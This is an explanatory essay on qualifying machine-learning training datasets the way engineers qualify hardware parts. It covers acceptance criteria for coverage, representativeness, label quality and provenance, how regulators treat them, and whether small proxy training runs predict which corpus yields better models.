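# Training datasets as qualified components: acceptance criteria and whether they predict failures

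## What it means to qualify a dataset as a component

In engineering, a qualified component is a part with recorded evidence that it meets its specification before it goes into a product. Aircraft instruments, satellite electronics and the chips in cars all go through some version of this process. A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Several groups of safety engineers have proposed treating datasets in much the same way, by specifying what a dataset must contain, measuring whether it does, and refusing to train on it if it falls short. This is appealing because a model's behaviour comes largely from its data, which engineers can inspect before training. It is harder to establish whether inspection catches the datasets that go on to produce bad models.

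### How industry qualifies a part

Welch (2010), in *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines*, found no universally accepted definition of qualification even within the US space industry, which has used the word for decades. According to Welch, successful qualifications share evidence that the part meets its design requirements with margin and holds up in the environment where it will work. That evidence comes from a test article similar enough to the one that will fly.

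Qualification usually begins with a specification of what the part must do and within what limits. Engineers then identify the critical characteristics, which are the few dimensions, materials or process steps that matter most for safe operation. They test samples, record the results, and accept or reject the part based on limits set beforehand.

Under AEC-Q100, the automotive industry's qualification standard for integrated circuits, for example, a maker runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and none of the 231 may fail. According to a comparison of military and automotive standards published by NASA, passing this test supports a claim of at most 1% failures at 90% confidence. If 1% of chips were bad, a sample of 231 would contain no bad chips only about 10% of the time (0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.098). The sample is far too small to estimate defect rates in parts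 per million, according to the same comparison. For those, the maker relies on controls over the production line.

Approval covers a part only while its design stays substantially the same. In US aviation law, the eCFR's *§ 21.619 Design changes* lets the maker of an approved article make minor changes without further approval, but a change big enough to require repeating most of the original investigation needs a new model designation and a new application. The European Space Agency's *Requirements for Qualification of Standard Electronic Components for Space Application* (2016) also limits a first approval to 24 months and requires new test data to extend it.

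### Training data, and the other data around it

A neural network contains many adjustable values, called parameters. In the most common form of training, a program feeds the network examples paired with correct answers, called labels, and adjusts the parameters to bring the network's outputs closer to those labels.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The images come from a driving simulator, in which each of eight human figures appears in 616 scripted scenarios.

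SMIRK's developers divided these images by purpose. Training data, about 80% of what they call development data, set the network's parameters. The rest was validation data, which guides the choices developers make around the network. They used it to set the confidence score, 0.448, above which the system counts something as a pedestrian. (Validation in machine learning is mostly a tuning step, whereas elsewhere in engineering it means confirming that a product suits its purpose.) Test data is used for neither training nor validation, and measures how the model performs on images it has not seen. SMIRK has two test sets, one for the developers' own use and one, the verification data, for engineers from another company who took no part in building the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that SMIRK's safety argument follows,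 explains why verification data is kept hidden. Developers who know which example the model fails on can train it until it passes that example without fixing the wider class of failure.

SMIRK's network was trained from scratch, but many current models, including language models, are trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain a general model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text or images not chosen for any single task, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for a particular use. A team can read a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples and compare it with a specification, but nobody can do that for a pretraining corpus of trillions of words. The effect of a fine-tuning set also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so approving only the fine-tuning set leaves much of the model's training unexamined.

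### Four families of measurement

SMIRK's developers wrote twenty requirements for their data. Other proposals use different terms, but most of their measures concern coverage, representativeness, label quality or provenance.

**Coverage** is the share of relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that appear in a dataset. The relevant conditions come from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which designers intend a system to work. SMIRK's requirements include pedestrians at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts that generated the images use only speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still or moves faster than 14.4 km/h. A literal coverage check would flag both gaps. The missing stationary pedestrian looks more serious, since later tests of the whole system include one. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying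 pedestrian crossings, repeats a similar case from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, in which detection software ignores a skateboard because it moves faster than the walkers in the training data.

The number of cases a dataset has to cover multiplies with each condition added. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a road-sign reader with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, without counting camera angle. According to the guidance, most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and developers should explain why the missing ones do not matter.

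**Representativeness** is how closely the proportions in a dataset match those the system will meet in use. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians. People under 20 are 23% of the Swedish population, 27% of those in pedestrian accidents and 12% of those in deadly ones, so the dataset has either too few children or about the right share, depending on the target. The designers aimed at deadly accidents and then adjusted for fairness. The 12.5% is also a share of the whole dataset, and children appear only in the verification data, not in the training images. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

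The two measures can conflict. A representative sample of ordinary driving will almost never combine fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road, so coverage of the hard cases has to come from another source.

**Label quality** is how often the answers attached to the examples are correct and consistent. In SMIRK, a label is a rectangle that must contain the whole pedestrian and may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box. Although the simulator has the exact position of every pixel of the pedestrian, one published image has a true box that is probably much larger because of a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm. The network drew a smaller box, which was scored as wrong.

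**Provenance** is the record of where data came from, who changed it and under what permission a developer uses it. SMIRK's provenance is close to the best possible because its scripts can regenerate every image. For footage from real streets, the record would name the city, the camera, the labelling firm and the licence. Datasheets for datasets are one standard format for this record. Even a perfect record does not guarantee that the images are useful.

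### Where the match is loose

| Step | For a part | For a dataset | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Function and limits | Required contents, amounts and label accuracy | Contents are not a function; someone must argue that they suffice for one |
| Critical characteristics | Features that safe working depends on | Conditions and labels that matter most, such as children at close range | Developers may learn which examples mattered only after training |
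| Test evidence | Samples run under stress | Counts, audits and repeat labelling | There is nothing to run, and no obvious equivalent of margin |
| Acceptance | A limit set in advance, such as no failures in 231 | Thresholds for each measure | Only a handful of SMIRK's twenty requirements contain a number |
| Requalification | After a design or process change, or on expiry | After adding, deleting or relabelling examples | A new model or task can call for a new check of unchanged data |

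Most of the looseness arises because a dataset's defects take effect only when someone trains a model on it, whereas a chip on a test bench runs much as it will in the car, only under heavier stress. Delseny and colleagues describe the gap between the behaviour engineers want and the behaviour they get as the sum of three errors. Let *f* be the wanted behaviour, *h\** the closest function that the chosen type of model can express, *ĥ* the best function obtainable from the given dataset, and *h′* the function that training finds. The step from *f* to *h\** is approximation error, from *h\** to *ĥ* estimation error, and from *ĥ* to *h′* optimisation error. Only estimation error depends directly on the dataset, so a sound dataset still yields a bad detector if developers choose too simple a network or the training algorithm settles on a poor solution.

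Whether a dataset is defective can also depend on the system that uses it. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) describe a drone that must recognise from its sensors when it has landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground can produce readings much like those of flight, so two nearly identical records have opposite labels, and the dataset is contradictory for a network with only those sensors. They suggest redesigning the system with more sensor inputs, which may separate the two cases. The task matters as much as the inputs. Street scenes without children might be adequate for training a detector used inside a fenced factory but dangerous for one used near a school.

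Parts engineers face a milder form of this problem. In *TSOA Data and Design Changes*, a US Federal Aviation Administration presentation, Cabe (2023) reminds applicants that an approval mark on an article does not show that the aircraft it is installed in meets its own airworthiness requirements. Welch lists faulty assumptions about reusing proven hardware among the typical ways qualification goes wrong. A dataset's approval would likewise have to name the kind of model and the use that the approval covers.

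Banks and Ashmore also suggest that training examples stand in for the lowest level of software requirements. In conventional safety-related software, engineers break requirements down until a programmer can turn each one into code, but in machine learning nobody writes that lowest level. On this view, a dataset resembles a specification more than a part, and checking it resembles a requirements review.

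### Dataset, process and model

A certificate could apply to the dataset, the process that made it, or the trained model. The European Space Agency audits the manufacturer's organisation and production line, and evaluates the component separately. Its scheme accepts only parts made with stable technology in continuous or frequent production runs. A dataset is often produced only once, so a process certificate would be based on less production history.

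For a dataset, the process includes the collection plan, the labelling instructions and the rules for settling disagreements. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a bush-fire detector for which at least three people must agree on each label. That rule makes errors less likely but doesn't show that any particular label is right. Certifying the dataset itself means checking a fixed version of the files against the dataset's criteria, while certifying the model means measuring its behaviour on independent data. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) places requirements and tests at the model level, partly because the model often comes from a separate team or an outside supplier.

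SMIRK's developers tested the data, the model and the complete braking system separately, because a result at one level did not determine the result at the next. For example, a badly sized bounding box counts as an error for the model, but braking for the object inside it could still be correct. Under the AMLAS guidance, developers must show that the data are good enough for a model to be able to meet its safety requirements, though data alone cannot guarantee that it will.

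Engineers also disagree about which data need to qualify. Some in Delseny's working group would require only the test set to be representative, because it provides the evidence of performance. This proposal was very controversial within the group. Critics expected that it would remove one layer of checking and that developers would discover weak training data late and expensively.

### What "predicts failure" would have to mean

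A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that someone later observes independently. For training data, this means an engineer can use a score taken before training to predict which models will fail, or where they will fail.

Testing whether a dataset's score predicts model failure requires many datasets, because researchers can't tell from one dataset and one model, however well documented, whether failures vary with the score. Researchers would score each dataset, train a model on each by the same procedure, and measure failures on data that wasn't used in the scoring or the training. The score predicts failure if lower-scoring datasets tend to produce worse models. It should also predict failure better than a trivial measure such as the number of examples. An acceptance threshold can pass datasets whose models fail and reject datasets whose models would have been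 fine, and a useful criterion keeps both errors rare.

A single dataset can support a prediction about where a model will fail. SMIRK's training images contain no children, so a coverage score would forecast more missed detections among children than among adults. The test plan reports children as a separate group, so the results could prove the forecast wrong. Any of the four families must yield a forecast that can be tested in this way before a threshold on it counts as evidence about the model and not only about the files.

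Some would qualify the dataset itself by requiring it to meet written criteria before training begins. Their premise, which Banks and Ashmore state outright, is that training data encodes the requirements of the trained system. Others would judge the data by the model it produces. Still others would certify only where the data came from, who changed it and under what permission, and use other evidence to assess the model's behaviour.

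## The case for accepting or rejecting a dataset before training

Engineers who write conventional safety-related software break each requirement into smaller ones and check at every level that these preserve its meaning. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, they also review the lowest-level requirements for accuracy and consistency, because code that correctly implements a wrong requirement is still wrong. A neural network gets its lowest-level requirements from examples. Banks and Ashmore therefore argue that nobody can claim such a network behaves correctly without examining how its training data expresses those requirements.

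They convert DO-178C's seven checks on low-level requirements into nine for data. Conformity to standards carries over unchanged, but other checks are adapted to require that the data be sufficient, unbiased and internally consistent, and that it include both normal and abnormal conditions. In their example of a drone that detects its own landing, any one sensor reading might be wrong, so the training data should include landings in which the altimeter shows 100 feet while everything else indicates touchdown. They consider it unreasonable to require cases in which three readings fail at once. An engineer can search the files for the altimeter cases without training a model.

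### Why check before training

A gap in a dataset is easiest to fix before training. If nobody drove the camera car at night, the team can see this from the timestamps and send the car out again. If the team finds the gap only after the finished model misses pedestrians, it must first work out whether the cause was the data, a network that was too small or a fault in training. It then has to collect images, retrain and test again. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warns in its guidance on machine learning that a developer who goes back to change the data may also need a new, independent test set. This argument is based on engineering experience and has no measured costs to support it.

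Developers can find some gaps in a dataset just by counting. The AMLAS guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Checking the data against a requirement for sex balance would have revealed this before training. The imbalance does not prove that the model works worse for women, but developers who found it would know to test for that.

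The engineers also argue that tests of a finished model cannot cover every condition of use. By the reasoning behind the 231-chip test, a team can be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below *p* if it makes no errors on *n* independent test images, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*. The same confidence in an error rate below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 images with no errors.

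By the same arithmetic, testing alone is impractical for the strictest systems. Railway signalling usually has to meet safety integrity level 4, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the mix of conditions in the test. Engineers therefore want evidence from how a system was built as well as from how it performed. A data check can show whether the model had any chance to learn the conditions that the tests rarely covered, although it cannot replace the testing.

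### From operating conditions to a verdict

The method has six steps. Engineers describe the operational design domain, write a dataset specification, turn it into measurable requirements, have someone verify the data independently, accept or reject the dataset, and record the reasons. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine et al., 2020) works through most of these steps for a system that reads railway signals from a camera on the train, a job drivers do today. The system's neural network receives one colour image, with a box marking the signal equipment, and estimates what the signal is showing.

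The system has to work day and night and in very variable weather, and some signals will be damaged or partly hidden. The team translates "day and night" into a measurable range of light levels or of the sun's elevation above the horizon. The high-level requirements omit most of the conditions that matter, so someone has to think of them. Train drivers know from experience that speed makes a signal harder to read, so the team adds speed to the list of conditions. Temperature doesn't affect how well a driver reads a signal, but it might affect a machine-learning algorithm.

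To avoid relying on intuition, Picard and colleagues follow the light from its source to the camera sensor and list what could change the image on the way. For example, a banked track tilts the railway signal in the picture, and vibration and rain also alter the image. The list is systematic but may be incomplete. They acknowledge that whether a condition matters depends on the learning algorithm, which the developers may not have chosen when they write the specification. They therefore propose refining the specification alongside the model, which weakens the idea of a single decision to accept or reject the dataset before training.

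The result is set out in three documents. The first is a general standard with about 50 recommendations for any safety-critical dataset. For example, developers should record images with equipment as close as possible to what the train will carry, and each type of signal should appear as often as it does in operation unless they can justify a difference. The second is a requirement specification, which applies these recommendations to the project and adds the conditions found by tracing the path of the light. The third is a verification plan with a procedure for checking each requirement. The work needs experts on railways, cameras and machine learning because none of them could identify all the requirements alone.

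The check on sun elevation shows the whole process on a small scale:

1. A program reads the time and GPS position of every image.
2. It calculates how high the sun stood and sorts the images into bands of elevation.
3. It compares the share in each band with the share in the specification.
4. The dataset passes if the error in every band is at most 10%.

The verification plan has to exist before anyone collects images, because this check is impossible if the camera did not record time and position. Picard and colleagues prefer automatic checks, which can cover every image and run again whenever the dataset changes. When a person has to judge, the plan must state how to draw the sample, what skills the inspector needs and how to decide.

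The published procedure does not specify whether the 10% limit is relative or in percentage points. If the specification calls for 5% of images to have the sun just above the horizon, where glare is worst, a relative limit requires a share between 4.5% and 5.5%. A limit in percentage points allows any share from zero to 15%, so a dataset with no low-sun images would pass.

Inspection can also find defects in how video data is split. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training images into the test set and makes the results over-optimistic. Picard and colleagues therefore require developers to keep neighbouring frames in the same set. They describe the procedures but report no verdict on a real dataset and no model trained on one. They show that engineers can write such checks, but not whether datasets that pass them produce better models.

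In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), Rabe proposes a mathematical link between operating conditions and data. Rabe defines the operating domain as a set of scenarios, each with a vehicle, other moving objects and an environment, and maps every data point to the scenarios it represents. A program could then check that each scenario appears, that it has a minimum number of examples, and that the examples are spread without bias. In the abstract, Rabe promises much smaller datasets with no loss of performance, but the paper lists the experiments that could show this as next steps.

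### Turning a landing approach into checks on images

For the railway camera, time and position are enough to calculate the sun's elevation. Other requirements concern where a vehicle is, but the dataset contains only what its camera saw. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. It uses the public dataset LARD (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Most of LARD's images are synthetic views of runways during approach and landing, and the rest are hand-labelled frames from real landings.

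The planned system works in three stages. The first uses a neural network to draw a box around the runway, the second finds the runway's four corners, and the third uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from those corners. Cappi and colleagues wrote data requirements for the first stage only.

The first step was to define a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft may be up to three nautical miles (about 5,556 metres) from the runway, within 4° of its centreline and descending at an angle of 2.2° to 3.8°. It may turn or roll by up to 10° either way and point its nose down by up to 8°.

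Two standard matrices convert these limits into pixels. One expresses the runway's corners relative to the camera, and the other projects them onto the image. In the simplest case, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* spans *fW/Z* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with a 60° horizontal field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide has *f* = 512/tan 30° ≈ 887. A runway 45 metres wide then spans about 7 pixels at three nautical miles and 133 pixels at 300 metres. An engineer can use a program to measure the bounding boxes and check whether the dataset contains runways across that whole range of sizes.

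Cappi and colleagues required that the source suit the task, the data cover the operating conditions, the distributions match those specified, and the labels be accurate. None of these four requirements has a numerical pass mark. To check coverage, they plotted aircraft positions inside the cone and airports on a world map. To check representativeness, they assumed that the test set was faithful to the operating conditions and compared the training set with it. They found few images in which the runway looked large, which could bias a model when the aircraft is close to the ground. They recommended further investigation rather than rejecting the dataset. They also left to future work whether the synthetic images were close enough to real ones.

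The team also restricted the system's specified operating conditions to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, the tool that produced the synthetic images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. This restriction is legitimate if the aircraft really does switch the system off at dusk, but it also means that a dataset can pass because its developers narrowed the requirement to fit it. A later extension with Microsoft Flight Simulator made the restriction unnecessary.

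Two years later, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reported larger problems with the original dataset. The method of sampling positions had produced unrealistic landings, and the dataset covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Checking the dataset against its specification could not have caught this omission, because the specification itself allowed only one runway. Engineers normally guard against such mistakes by validating requirements separately, with people who know how the system will be used. Requirements expressed through a dataset still need that validation.

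The new version also shows that inspection is good at catching obviously useless images before training. Its design called for 30 images of each of about 980 runways from each of five sources, or about 147,000 images. About 110,000 remained after quality control. The team removed images in which the camera was inside a hillside, the runway markings had disappeared or the runway surface rose and fell implausibly.

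### What happens when the data falls short

AMLAS structures the data stage more fully than Picard and colleagues do. Developers start with the model's safety requirements and derive requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They write a report explaining why data that met these requirements would make a safe model possible. They then produce the development, test and verification sets, log their decisions, check the data, and assemble the results into a written safety argument.

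In one of the guidance's examples, the model must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. A pedestrian fills many pixels, so "location" needs a definition. The data requirement is therefore that labellers record the part of the body closest to the road.

A team can still use a dataset that fails a requirement if it justifies the gap in writing or limits the system's use. It can also collect more data. Under AMLAS, developers must justify any discrepancy between the data and its requirements, and the guidance allows for some remaining gaps. For instance, nobody can reasonably collect footage of small children crossing in front of fast cars. Banks and Ashmore suggest restricting where a drone may fly until more data is available.

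AMLAS lets a team justify gaps in its dataset, which is sensible because no dataset for open roads will ever be complete. But much of the decision then depends on whoever reads the justification rather than on the threshold. A team close to its deadline can find reasons for almost any gap, and AMLAS has no criterion for rejecting a reason as inadequate.

Aviation regulators place data verification at both ends of development. Engineers traditionally draw a system's development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. A 2021 report by EASA and the company Daedalean describes a W-shaped version for machine learning, which adds data management, training and their checks in the middle. Developers manage the data before they train the model, and a step called independent data and learning verification comes towards the end.

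Under EASA's later guidance, the developer must confirm that the operating conditions were right and that the training, validation and test sets met their requirements. EASA considers that the developer can start this check earlier but cannot complete it until the finished model has passed verification on the hardware that will run it. An aviation dataset therefore gets only provisional acceptance before training.

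EASA also wants tests of the model to cover all pairs of operating parameters. If that means every pair of values, coverage becomes much easier to achieve. The AMLAS road-sign reader has 16,856 combinations of values but only 1,107 pairs. One image covers six pairs, but each of the 43 signs must still appear at each of the eight levels of occlusion, so the test set needs at least 344 images. A set that covers every pair might still omit some combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

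For models that a developer buys ready-made, EASA requires the data management process only for a test set, and the developer can rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training process. This concession is practical because a buyer rarely has the supplier's data, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that training data carries the requirements and must therefore be verified. If good tests and documentation can be enough for a purchased model, a critic will ask why they are not enough for one built in-house.

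### How much of this is in the rules

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a review by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes the specification's lifecycle for datasets, which runs from requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. The specification also names properties that a safe dataset should have, including accuracy, completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. Independence here means that information does not leak between datasets, for instance through neighbouring video frames.

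ISO/IEC 5259-2, also from 2024, applies to data for machine learning in any industry. It defines ways to measure data quality, such as the proportion of records that have labels. The organisation using the standard chooses which measures to apply and what result is good enough.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act legally requires similar properties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine the data for bias and identify gaps. The article sets no numerical thresholds. It does not apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. However, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it makes new AI rules under those laws.

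Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products.

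One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Once the EU has officially published the reference to a harmonised standard, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared. The rest were still in development, including prEN 18284, the draft on the quality and governance of datasets, which is meant to give companies a way to meet Article 10.

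| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it contributes | Numerical limits for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Properties and a lifecycle for road-vehicle datasets | Developers set their own |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Published | Definitions of data quality measures | Users set their own |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, applying from December 2027 | Legal duties on data quality and governance | None |
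| prEN 18284 | Draft | A planned route to meeting Article 10 | No final text |
| AMLAS | Published guidance | Four kinds of data requirement and a safety argument | Only in examples |
| EASA guidance | Published guidance | Data checks before training and after model verification | Developers set their own |

These texts name the same properties to check but let the developer set the thresholds. One reason is that no single coverage figure could suit both a runway detector and a hiring tool. China's standard for generative AI does set numerical limits, but only on harmful content in training text. The European approach makes compliance harder for outsiders to check, because two companies can follow the same standard with very different thresholds.

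### What driving datasets document

Abbaspour and colleagues also examined how much of the evidence required by ISO/PAS 8800 published work on driving data provides. They assessed nine references against nine properties, and counted a property as explicit only if the documentation described a specific mechanism or record that supported it. Four references were datasets of real driving: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X. The others were two simulators, a survey of datasets with unusual events, a study of data leakage and a tool for checking data.

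All four driving datasets had explicit evidence that their contents corresponded to real scenes, that processing had not corrupted them, and that others could trace and check the results. This evidence came from calibrated sensors, documented file structures and public evaluation code. The datasets had only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. None came with a count of the labels an audit had found to be wrong, targets for which conditions to include, or a comparison of its mix of scenes with what a car would meet in use.

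Evidence of independence was weaker still, with partial evidence for KITTI and none for the other three datasets. This matters because, according to the leakage study, nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2, often revisit the same places in their training and test data. When the training and test data were separated geographically, the measured performance of map-building models fell significantly. An engineer could have found the overlap from the location records alone. The overlap had inflated the models' measured performance, which is different from causing them to fail.

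These ratings describe only the documentation, so a dataset might still have excellent labels that nobody audited in public. Researchers built these datasets to compare algorithms, not for use in cars, so it would be unfair to treat them as failed components. But the review shows that a manufacturer could not qualify any of the four from its published documentation alone, and would have to audit the labels, write coverage targets and check for leakage itself.

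### Where the thresholds come from

The engineers say that the thresholds for accepting a dataset come from the risk analysis of the whole system. This is their reply to the objection that a threshold is arbitrary, and that the 10% for sun elevation could just as well be 5% or 20%. Analysts identify how a model error could contribute to harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. According to AMLAS, they can base that decision on the performance of an existing system, on safety standards, or on the views of experts and users. They then turn the acceptable risk into requirements for the model, and those into requirements for the data.

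Some acceptance criteria can be derived directly from the system's requirements. If aviation documents allow an aircraft to approach the runway at 3.8°, the dataset needs approaches at 3.8°. If a system must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres, labels that are off by a metre are not accurate enough. The tolerable error rate *p* from the risk analysis also determines the minimum number of test images, *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

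Engineers cannot derive the amount of training data they need from the risk analysis alone. Suppose the analysis allows the model to miss a fraction *r* of pedestrians in low sun, and let *e(n)* be the fraction it misses after training on *n* low-sun images. The threshold should be the smallest *n* for which *e(n)* ≤ *r*. The risk analysis provides *r* but not *e*, which depends on the network, the training method and the rest of the dataset.

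Picard and colleagues describe the same difficulty when they compare training data with the navigation databases that aircraft already use. The precision needed in a runway's coordinates can be derived entirely from the precision required of the flight path and the algorithm that calculates it. With machine learning, the algorithm comes from the data, so the link is much harder to establish. They also warn that small biases in training data can affect a system in nearly unpredictable ways. If so, a tolerance of 10% could be too loose for one condition and needlessly strict for another.

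The published numbers support this. Picard and colleagues do not derive their 10%. Abbaspour and colleagues propose requiring at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. In their worked example, reviewers confirm that this number is statistically adequate for the operating conditions, but the paper contains no calculation. On its own, the requirement would exclude a set of 9,000 carefully chosen images but allow 10,000 fully annotated pictures of the same street. Another of their requirements allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. A dataset with every pedestrian in full view would satisfy it, although partly hidden pedestrians are among the hardest to detect.

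A numerical acceptance criterion can be wrong even when its origin is clear. AMLAS illustrates completeness with a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure. The data should include, as a minimum, patients with levels of bilirubin, which the liver clears from the blood, from 5.13 to 32.49. These figures match a commonly used normal range of 0.3 to 1.9 milligrams per decilitre, converted to micromoles per litre. People whose livers are failing often have levels many times higher, so a dataset could meet this minimum and still lack the patients for whom the prediction matters most.

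Hazard analysis methods do not set acceptance thresholds either. In one that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend, reviewers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a dataset. A dataset with no pedestrians at night is clearly defective, but one with fewer is defective only if the count falls below some number, which the method does not provide.

The engineers could fairly answer that hardware thresholds are conventional too, since nothing in physics requires a chipmaker to test exactly 231 chips. But passing that test supports a definite claim about how many chips would fail under the same conditions. The dataset threshold is weak because nobody has shown what passing it implies, so having 10,000 annotated images supports no comparable claim about the model.

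This objection doesn't apply to every reason for rejecting a dataset. A team with no night images has little basis for expecting its model to work at night, and it can see that without knowing *e(n)*. It can also reject a dataset for contradictory labels, corrupted files or test images that duplicate the training set without knowing *e(n)*. It does need *e(n)* to set thresholds on amounts and proportions. To estimate it, the team has to train the network on datasets with different numbers of low-sun images and count the pedestrians the network misses each time.

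## The case for judging data by the model trained on it

Researchers who build corpora for language models routinely train models on different datasets, compare the results, and keep the dataset that produced the best model. In their view, data is good if training on it improves the model at its task. A score calculated from the files alone does not measure that improvement.

Wang, Wu and colleagues express this definition as a formula in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). Let θ(*D*, λ) be the model trained on dataset *D* with settings λ, and let ℓ(θ(*D*, λ)) be its error on text kept out of training. The best candidate dataset is the one with the lowest error when each is trained with its own best λ. Coverage and label quality are not in the formula, so they matter only if they change this error.

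Some data that looks worthless helps the model trained on it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of web text and added documents whose words they had shuffled. An inspector would probably reject such documents. Adding them made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but a model with 330 million eventually predicted normal text better with them than without them, in all but the most extreme mixture. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a larger model can still learn from shuffled text which words tend to occur together. They expect false statements to do real harm, however. They also measured only text prediction and benchmark answers, not safe behaviour.

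The value of a source also depends on the rest of the dataset, so a single score for the source can't predict its effect in every dataset. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took several web corpora and replaced a third of each with Wikipedia, books and other sources that developers usually consider good. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, this raised the score of a model trained on C4, an older web corpus, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score for the researchers' own, more heavily filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.9.

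### Fixing everything except the data

Before DataComp-LM, researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in design or training, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in results came from the data. Li and colleagues standardised the models, training and tests. They supplied 240 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose which documents to keep, or add their own, and train a model with supplied code and fixed settings. The model's results on 53 tests are the dataset's score.

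Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would take too much compute, so researchers train small proxy models on the data to forecast how a large one would perform. Li and colleagues checked these forecasts by testing ten data curation methods at four model sizes. The compute figures are in hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | H100 hours per run | Correlation with scores at 6.9 billion |
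|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 0.96 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 0.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | – |

The smallest run uses less than 1% of the compute of the largest, and its scores still correlate fairly well with the large model's. But the comparison covers only ten methods, and the team could not study run-to-run variation in enough depth.

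These experiments can detect problems that a list of sources would miss. Li and colleagues extracted text from the same web pages with three tools. Models trained on the text from two of them scored 24.1 and 24.5, but a model trained on the text files that Common Crawl supplies scored only 20.7.

### How often small runs pick the better corpus

A team that trains one large model on its chosen corpus doesn't learn whether a rejected corpus would have done better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 candidate corpora by training 1,050 models, one for each combination of corpus, model size (14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and random seed (three seeds). A random seed determines a model's starting values and the order in which it processes the data, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

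The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. In each pair, the better corpus is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' results favor the same corpus. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. Results from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80%, so they favored the worse corpus in roughly 60 of the 300 pairs.

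The forecast took little compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so compute grows with the square of model size. A 150-million-parameter run therefore uses about 0.15² ≈ 2% of the compute of a full run at 1 billion parameters. A team could try all 25 corpora with about half the compute of one full run.

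This comes close to the test of predictive validity described earlier, but the outcome is average performance on exam-style questions, which is very different from dangerous failure. The 80% also averages over easy and hard choices. A team deciding between its two best corpora will probably choose correctly less often, although a wrong choice matters less when the two are nearly equal.

The accuracy of the forecasts varied greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, researchers could predict the ranking with about 100,000 times less compute than a full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, only forecasts from partly trained versions of the largest models did much better than chance.

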